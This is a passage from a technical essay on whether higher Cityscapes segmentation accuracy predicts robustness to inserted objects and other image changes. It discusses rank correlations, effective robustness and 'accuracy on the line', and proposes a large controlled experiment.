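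A model can also rank first on the benchmark by improving on classes that hardly affect the insertion test. In Tao and colleagues' comparison, the version of NVIDIA SemSeg that scored 85.1% had the best result on 16 of the 19 classes, all except trucks, buses and trains. Its IoU for trains was 85.8%, against 91.6% for SDCNet, and the two models scored the same on buses. Most of its lead over SDCNet came from walls, fences, riders, motorcycles and poles.

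NVIDIA SemSeg could therefore lead on mIoU without being better at large vehicles, the classes most likely to produce an inconsistency. This would explain why it did not fail less often than lower-scoring models, but not why it failed more often. The evidence is also weak, because NVIDIA SemSeg was 1 point better than SDCNet on trucks, trains are rare in Cityscapes, and Woodlief and colleagues do not break down the failures by class.

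## Analyses that would show whether accuracy and robustness diverge

Five models are too few to separate these explanations, or even to show that a higher Cityscapes score usually goes with more failures. If score and failures were unrelated, the two highest-ranked of five models would still have the most failures in one experiment out of ten, because there are ten ways to pick two models from five. A better test needs many more models and control images that Woodlief and colleagues did not have.

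### What would count as divergence

Accuracy and robustness could diverge to three degrees. In the mildest, a shortfall, more accurate models still do better on altered images, but the most accurate ones do worse than the trend among other models predicts. In the second, accuracy on unaltered images does not predict accuracy on altered ones. In the most severe, a reversal, models that are more accurate on unaltered images do worse on altered ones.

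Suppose that among older models, each extra point of mIoU on clean images goes with an extra point on images with inserted objects, and that one of these models scores 80% on clean images and 70% on altered ones. A new model that scores 85% on clean images should then score 75% on altered ones. If it scores 73%, it falls 2 points short of the trend but is still the better choice. If it scores 68%, it does worse than the older model on altered images, and the older model is the better choice for a buyer who cares about inserted objects.

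The 2022 failure counts weakly suggest a reversal, with higher-mIoU models producing more inconsistencies. The rank correlation between the five models' mIoU and their number of inconsistencies is between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the unpublished order of the three lower-ranked models. With only five models, a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in 12.

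### Fourteen networks beside patches of snow

The patch study by Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues includes 14 networks, enough for a worked example. The table ranks them by clean accuracy and shows their accuracy on uncovered pixels when heavy artificial snow covers half of the image. The last two columns compare the accuracy under snow with a prediction based on clean accuracy, which is explained below.

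| Network | Clean | Beside snow | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet23 | 83.2% | 65.1% | 67.2% | -2.1 |
| BiSeNet (ResNet-101) | 82.3% | 68.2% | 66.0% | +2.2 |
| PIDNet-L | 82.1% | 67.4% | 65.7% | +1.7 |
| PSPNet | 81.6% | 60.4% | 65.0% | -4.6 |
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 74.5% | 64.0% | +10.5 |
| DDRNet23-Slim | 80.8% | 60.4% | 63.8% | -3.4 |
| DeepLabV3 (ResNet) | 80.6% | 66.1% | 63.5% | +2.6 |
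| PIDNet-M | 80.6% | 67.1% | 63.5% | +3.6 |
| PIDNet-S | 80.0% | 61.2% | 62.7% | -1.5 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3% | 69.9% | 61.7% | +8.2 |
| BiSeNet (ResNet-18) | 78.0% | 62.0% | 59.8% | +2.2 |
| DeepLabV3 (MobileNet) | 76.7% | 59.9% | 58.0% | +1.9 |
| ICNet | 72.7% | 47.6% | 52.3% | -4.7 |
| BiSeNet (X39) | 70.6% | 51.3% | 49.3% | +2.0 |

Rank correlation uses only each network's place in the two orderings. If $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s two places and $n$ is the number of networks, then

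$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Networks with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy together. The formula is exact only when there are no ties, but the few ties here change the results by less than 0.01.

For all 14 networks, the squared rank differences add up to 200, so the correlation is $1 - 1200/2730$, or 0.56. For the ten networks above 79%, they add up to 170 and the correlation is -0.03. Leaving the two SegFormers out of those ten raises it to 0.30. An analyst could therefore use the same table to argue that more accurate networks are more robust or that accuracy doesn't matter, depending on which networks they include.

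All three figures are imprecise. Approximate 95% intervals run from about 0 to 0.85 for the 14 networks, -0.7 to 0.6 for the ten, and -0.55 to 0.85 for the eight. These intervals are too narrow, because they treat every network as independent, and the 14 come from only seven designs.

### Narrow ranges and model families

A correlation shrinks when the models in a comparison have similar clean scores, even if nothing about the models changes. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, and the spread of clean scores narrows to a fraction $k$ of its full width, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of $r$ becomes

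$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

If accuracy and robustness have a correlation of 0.8 across all models, the correlation falls to 0.32 among leading models whose accuracy varies only a quarter as much. The top nine Cityscapes entries are within 0.6 points of one another, so a test of those nine would probably find almost no correlation, whether or not accuracy is related to robustness in general.

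In the snow test, the Pearson correlation for all 14 networks is 0.79, higher than the rank correlation because the two weakest networks are far below the rest on both scores. The clean scores of the ten best networks vary about 31% as much as those of all 14, so the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.37 among the ten. The actual correlation is -0.06, but it is 0.37 when the SegFormers are excluded. The narrower range seems to account for much of the fall from 0.79, and the unusual SegFormer family for the rest.

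Five of the seven designs appear in more than one version, which gives nine pairs of networks with the same design. In all nine pairs, the version with higher clean accuracy is also more accurate beside heavy snow, though some of the margins are small. If the order of versions within each design were random, this would happen once in 288 times. The pattern also holds for all nine pairs under the strongest brightness change and for eight of the nine under the strongest noise.

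Among versions of the same design, the more accurate one was nearly always more robust too, but clean accuracy was a much less reliable guide to robustness when choosing between designs. An analysis of many models should report the comparisons within and between designs separately. A single correlation across all models mixes the two, and it would give a design with ten entries ten times the weight of a design with one.

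### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to detect a shortfall. They tested 204 classifiers trained mostly on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and argued that a robustness score should first allow for clean accuracy. They draw a trend line $\beta$ through ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on altered images from clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below the line:

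$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{altered}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

The predictions in the snow table come from a straight line fitted to the 12 networks that rely mainly on convolution. On this line, accuracy beside the snow rises by about 1.4 points for each extra point of clean accuracy. DDRNet23 has an effective robustness of -2.1, and SegFormer-B1 has +10.5. The SegFormers' advantage is much larger than the scatter among the other networks, which all fall within 4.7 points of the line.

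A least-squares line always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with clean accuracy across the models used to fit it. An analyst who fits one line to all the models will therefore find no correlation between accuracy and effective robustness, however robust the models are. To look for a shortfall among the most accurate models, the analyst has to fit the line to the other models and check whether the most accurate ones fall below it.

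When the line is fitted only to the nine less accurate convolutional networks, DDRNet23 is 1.7 points below it, while BiSeNet with ResNet-101 and PIDNet-L are 2.7 and 2.1 points above it. The three most accurate networks therefore show no common shortfall. However, extending the line beyond the models used to fit it is risky because the true trend may bend. A large study should include enough models just below the highest accuracies to check for a bend.

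A model with high effective robustness can still perform poorly on altered images. Taori and colleagues took classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks and tested them on neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people but which classifiers often label differently. On one of these tests, the classifiers were on average 6.7 points above the trend. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network with ordinary training, because their clean accuracy had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a training method changes accuracy on altered images.

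### Accuracy on the line

How well the trend line fits is evidence about whether accuracy and robustness diverge. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, mostly on image classification. They plotted accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on changed ones, using a probit scale on both axes. On this scale, a step from 95% to 96% is about four times as long as a step from 50% to 51%, since the first removes a fifth of the remaining errors.

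The points often lay almost exactly on a line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variance with a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 99.0% with artificial fog, and 98.4% with satellite images from later years. Training longer or on more images of the same kind moved models along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical case in which this happens. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and the change in conditions multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, and also shifts them in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

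$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{altered}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. With a ratio of 0.7, a model at 90% falls to about 82% and one at 95% falls to about 88%, so the order stays the same.

The result depends on the shift being independent of the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, the linear relationship may not hold. This matters for insertion tests because many testing tools search for edits that make a model fail. If the search uses one model, the test set will consist largely of that model's failures, making the comparison with other models unfair.

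Selecting images by one model's errors can also distort the whole trend across models. Taori and colleagues found this with ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Scores were close to chance for classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 and rose steeply with accuracy above that point. Woodlief and colleagues filtered mildly in the opposite direction by discarding photographs that their top-ranked model had labelled poorly.

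### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variance, but this rose to 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images. The most striking exception was Camelyon17, in which models have to detect breast cancer in microscope images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% on the new one.

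None of these exceptions is a reversal, but Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for reversals and found them, first in Camelyon17. They took ten pre-trained networks and retrained only the final layer of each, from ten random starting points, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on the training hospitals were less accurate on the new one.

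They then showed how easily one can miss this reversal. When they plotted only the versions with ten passes, with all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band. Clean accuracy was similar across the points, accuracy at the new hospital varied widely, and no reversal was visible. They criticise other studies for discarding every model below the best clean accuracy, which leaves only a "thin vertical slice" of the plot. A test of only the leading Cityscapes entries would have the same flaw.

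Teney and colleagues also prove that a reversal can occur in a very simple model. Some of the model's inputs have the same relationship to the answer under all conditions, while others are reliable only under the training conditions. Adding an unreliable input lowers the error on familiar data but raises it on new data if conditions change enough. Context in a street scene could have the same effect, because a network that uses cars to help find the road could make more errors when the cars are removed.

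Reversals appeared to varying extents in four of five further datasets, including one with birds on misleading backgrounds. This establishes that reversals occur, but not how common they are. All of these tasks assign one label to a whole image or text, and some of the clearest patterns came from a training method designed to produce unusual models.

Noisy labels can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour was a partly misleading cue. Accuracy on clean and altered images rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The reversal disappeared when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. Cityscapes' detailed labels are fairly clean, but some leading entries also train on labels produced by another network, so a study should record which models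 use them.

### What a positive trend can hide

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question the common finding that accurate models are also more robust. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that most benchmarks used to test this never change the misleading cues enough to hurt a model that depends on them. If so, a strong positive trend between accuracy and robustness would be a sign of a weak test. A later version of the paper derives conditions under which a test does expose such dependence, and shows that the trend, known as accuracy on the line, disappears when they hold.

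Fog leaves the arrangement of the street intact, which is a good reason not to treat fog results as evidence about inserted objects. But it would be circular to accept only tests in which robustness does not rise with accuracy, because then no result could show that accurate models are robust. Before researchers look at how the models rank, they need separate evidence that an edit, such as removing a bus's usual surroundings, changes the cues available to the models.

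The trend across a whole test set can also be positive even if there are groups of images on which more accurate models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, and found some that contained more than half of the test set. In an example from MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

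A search for images that reverse the ranking of models will find some by chance, so a segmentation study should choose its groups of images in advance. It could group them by the share of a vehicle that the inserted object hides, and by the hidden object's class and distance from the camera. If the search comes first, the study should check the resulting groups on models that were not used in the search.

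### Why drops and averages mislead

The drop from clean to altered accuracy often makes weak models look robust. Suppose altered accuracy follows a line with intercept $a$ and slope $b$. Then

$$\text{drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - (a + bA_{\text{clean}}) = (1-b)A_{\text{clean}} - a$$

If $b$ is below 1, more accurate models lose more accuracy even when they all lie exactly on the line. Under the heaviest snow, for example, hardly any network could label the covered pixels. DDRNet23 lost 64.7 points there from its overall clean accuracy and BiSeNet with X39 lost 50.0, but their accuracies on those pixels differed by only about 2 points. On the uncovered pixels, the slope was above 1, so more accurate networks tended to lose less.

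Chance errors in the clean score make this worse, because that score is used both to rank the models and to calculate the drop. Two equally good models might score 85.5% and 84.5% on clean images and 80% each on altered ones. The higher-ranked model then has the larger drop, 5.5 points against 4.5, only by chance. An experimenter can avoid this problem by ranking the models on one set of photographs and measuring drops on another.

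Averages can hide rare severe failures. Agnihotri and colleagues partly address this by scoring each model on the type of image damage it handles worst, instead of averaging across types. Their score still averages over all images within that type, so a severe failure on a single image would not show.

Counting severe failures directly takes many images. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 edits, 100,000 edits will produce about ten such failures, though chance alone could easily make the count as low as 4 or as high as 17. A tester can learn more from fewer images by testing mostly difficult cases, such as a car that hides half of a bus, and then weighting the results by how often such cases occur.

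### A decisive experiment

A study large enough to answer the question is feasible. *Backbone Matters* (2026) compared 52 segmentation models on BDD100K, another street-scene dataset, though only on unaltered images. Its results also make it less of a concern that the 2022 test compared mIoU rankings with losses in pixel accuracy, because the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 52 models. A handful of similar models could still rank differently on the two scores, so a new study should report both.

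The analysis should include at least 60 models, from FCN-8s at about 65% mIoU to the current leaders at almost 87%, with several sizes from each of a dozen or more families. If there were no association, the 95% interval for the correlation would extend about 0.27 on either side of zero with 60 independent models, and about 0.9 with five. The interval would be wider if the models were similar, so the number of families matters as much as the number of models.

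Most of the leading models have no public code, but the Cityscapes organisers could still include them in a robustness test. The organisers hold the hidden labels for the 1,525 test photographs, so they could insert objects into those photographs, publish the edited images without labels and let research groups upload predictions as they do now. The inserted cars and people should come from test photographs too. A single deadline soon after the images are released would leave little time to tune models to the edits.

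Developers have chosen models by their scores on those 1,525 photographs for years, so the study also needs new ones. Labelling 200 photographs from other cities would take about 300 hours, at an hour and a half each. Nobody should remove a photograph because a particular model segments it poorly.

Repeated training would show how much of a model's result is due to chance. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues averaged five runs, but each run used the same pre-trained networks. Researchers should train five copies of each of perhaps a dozen open designs from different random starting points, and save each copy at several stages. If two copies of one design differ as much on inserted objects as two different designs do, a ranking based on one copy of each design means little. The saved stages would also show any reversals during training like those in Camelyon17.

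Clean accuracy needs to be measured on more than one test set when models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared classifiers trained on either of two image collections and reached contradictory conclusions about their robustness, depending on which collection supplied the clean test. It therefore predicts accuracy on altered images from both clean scores together. For street scenes, the two scores could come from Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, since several strong models were trained on both.

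Finally, the analysis has to treat the street, not the edit, as the unit. If each photograph has 44 edits and the results for two edits of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.1, then 150,000 edits provide only about as much information as 28,000 independent ones. Miller and colleagues saw a related effect on CIFAR-10, where filling a test set with near-copies of a few images made models' scores on changed images much more erratic.

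Resampling by scene deals with this. A program draws photographs at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and includes every edit of each one. It then recomputes the correlation and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the middle 95% of these correlations shows how much the result depends on which scenes are in the test. Resampling model families in the same way shows how much it depends on which models are tested.

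The researchers should fix in advance what would count as each kind of divergence:

- **Reversal:** the whole interval for the correlation between clean and altered accuracy is below zero.
- **No association:** the whole interval is close to zero, say between -0.3 and 0.3. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough, because a small study nearly always produces one.
- **Shortfall:** the correlation is positive, but the leaders fall below a trend line fitted to other models.

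Researchers should apply the same approach to severe failures. A failure could count as severe when a vehicle or person that was correctly labelled before the edit loses the right label on more than half of its visible pixels. This definition would also capture failures on small pedestrians, which a criterion based on a one-point drop over the whole image would miss.

### Control images

Inserting a car in front of a bus leaves traces of editing, hides part of the bus and adds a recognisable object to the scene. Three control images for every insertion would separate the effects of these changes.

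| Image | Traces of editing | Part of the bus hidden | Recognisable object added |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object pasted back into its own place | Yes | No | No |
| A neutral patch in the shape of the car, in front of the bus | Yes | Yes | No |
| The car on empty road, clear of the bus | Yes | No | Yes |
| The car in front of the bus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four images are scored on the same pixels of the bus, the ones still visible in the last image. Suppose a model's accuracy on them falls by 0.2 points with the object pasted back, 3.2 with the patch, 0.7 with the car on empty road and 5.7 with the car in front of the bus. Once the 0.2 is subtracted, hiding part of the bus lowers accuracy by 3.0 points by itself, and adding a car elsewhere lowers it by 0.5. The remaining 2.0 points ($5.7 - 3.2 - 0.7 + 0.2$) arise only when a recognisable object hides part of the bus. Repeating the calculation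 for every model shows which of these drops are larger in models with higher clean accuracy.

The control that copies an object's pixels back into the same photograph has to apply the same resizing, blending and compression as for an inserted car, because copying them unchanged would reproduce the original photograph. The object keeps its real shadow, so this control can't show the effect of a missing shadow. To measure that effect, the tester would need a second version of each insertion with a realistic shadow.

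A network may still treat a grey patch with the outline of a car as a car, or the patch may disrupt its predictions simply by being unusual. Testing two or three fillings, such as plain grey, blurred road and a scrambled texture, would show whether the choice matters. The car placed on empty road also covers part of the scene, even if only asphalt, and it is more out of place in the middle of a junction than in a lane. Testers should vary how plausible its position is, because a network that relies on context should lose more accuracy when the car is somewhere unusual.

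### What each explanation predicts

With these images, the competing explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on context | Car on empty road and object pasted back | More accurate models lose more on objects that the car doesn't touch |
| Missing visual information | Neutral patch and car, both in front of the bus | The patch does nearly as much harm as the car |
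| Traces of editing | Object pasted back and untouched photograph | More accurate models already lose more here |
| Familiar photographs | Edits of training photographs and of new ones | The extra failures occur only on training photographs |
| EfficientPS's output rules | Its final labels and its semantic branch alone | The semantic branch fails about as often as other models |
| Architecture | Families with similar clean accuracy | Whole families lie above or below the trend line |
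| Pre-training | One network with different pre-training | Broader pre-training raises effective robustness |
| Tuning to the leaderboard | Test photographs and new photographs, both unedited | The leaders' advantage shrinks before anyone inserts an object |

Training set size and variety need separate tests. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that training image classifiers on a random subset of their usual data changes their accuracy but not their effective robustness. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, training on larger and more varied collections sometimes put classifiers above the trend. Several were 1 or 2 points above it on newly collected photographs, and one was 7.4 points above on a test with neighbouring video frames. But another classifier, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the trend on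 the new photographs. If segmentation behaves the same way, adding more Cityscapes images should move a model along the trend, and only adding different kinds of images should move it above.

Plotting accuracy against distance from the edit, separately for each architecture family, would show whether attention or a large receptive field spreads the disturbance. If so, errors should appear far from the inserted car as well as beside it, whereas they should stay on the bus if the only problem is that the bus is harder to recognise.

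Researchers could start on two rows of the table without new photographs, because the code for the 2022 test is public. They could count the failures on training and validation photographs separately, once they find out which images each set of weights was trained on. They could also rescore EfficientPS on the 150,000 edits using only its semantic branch.
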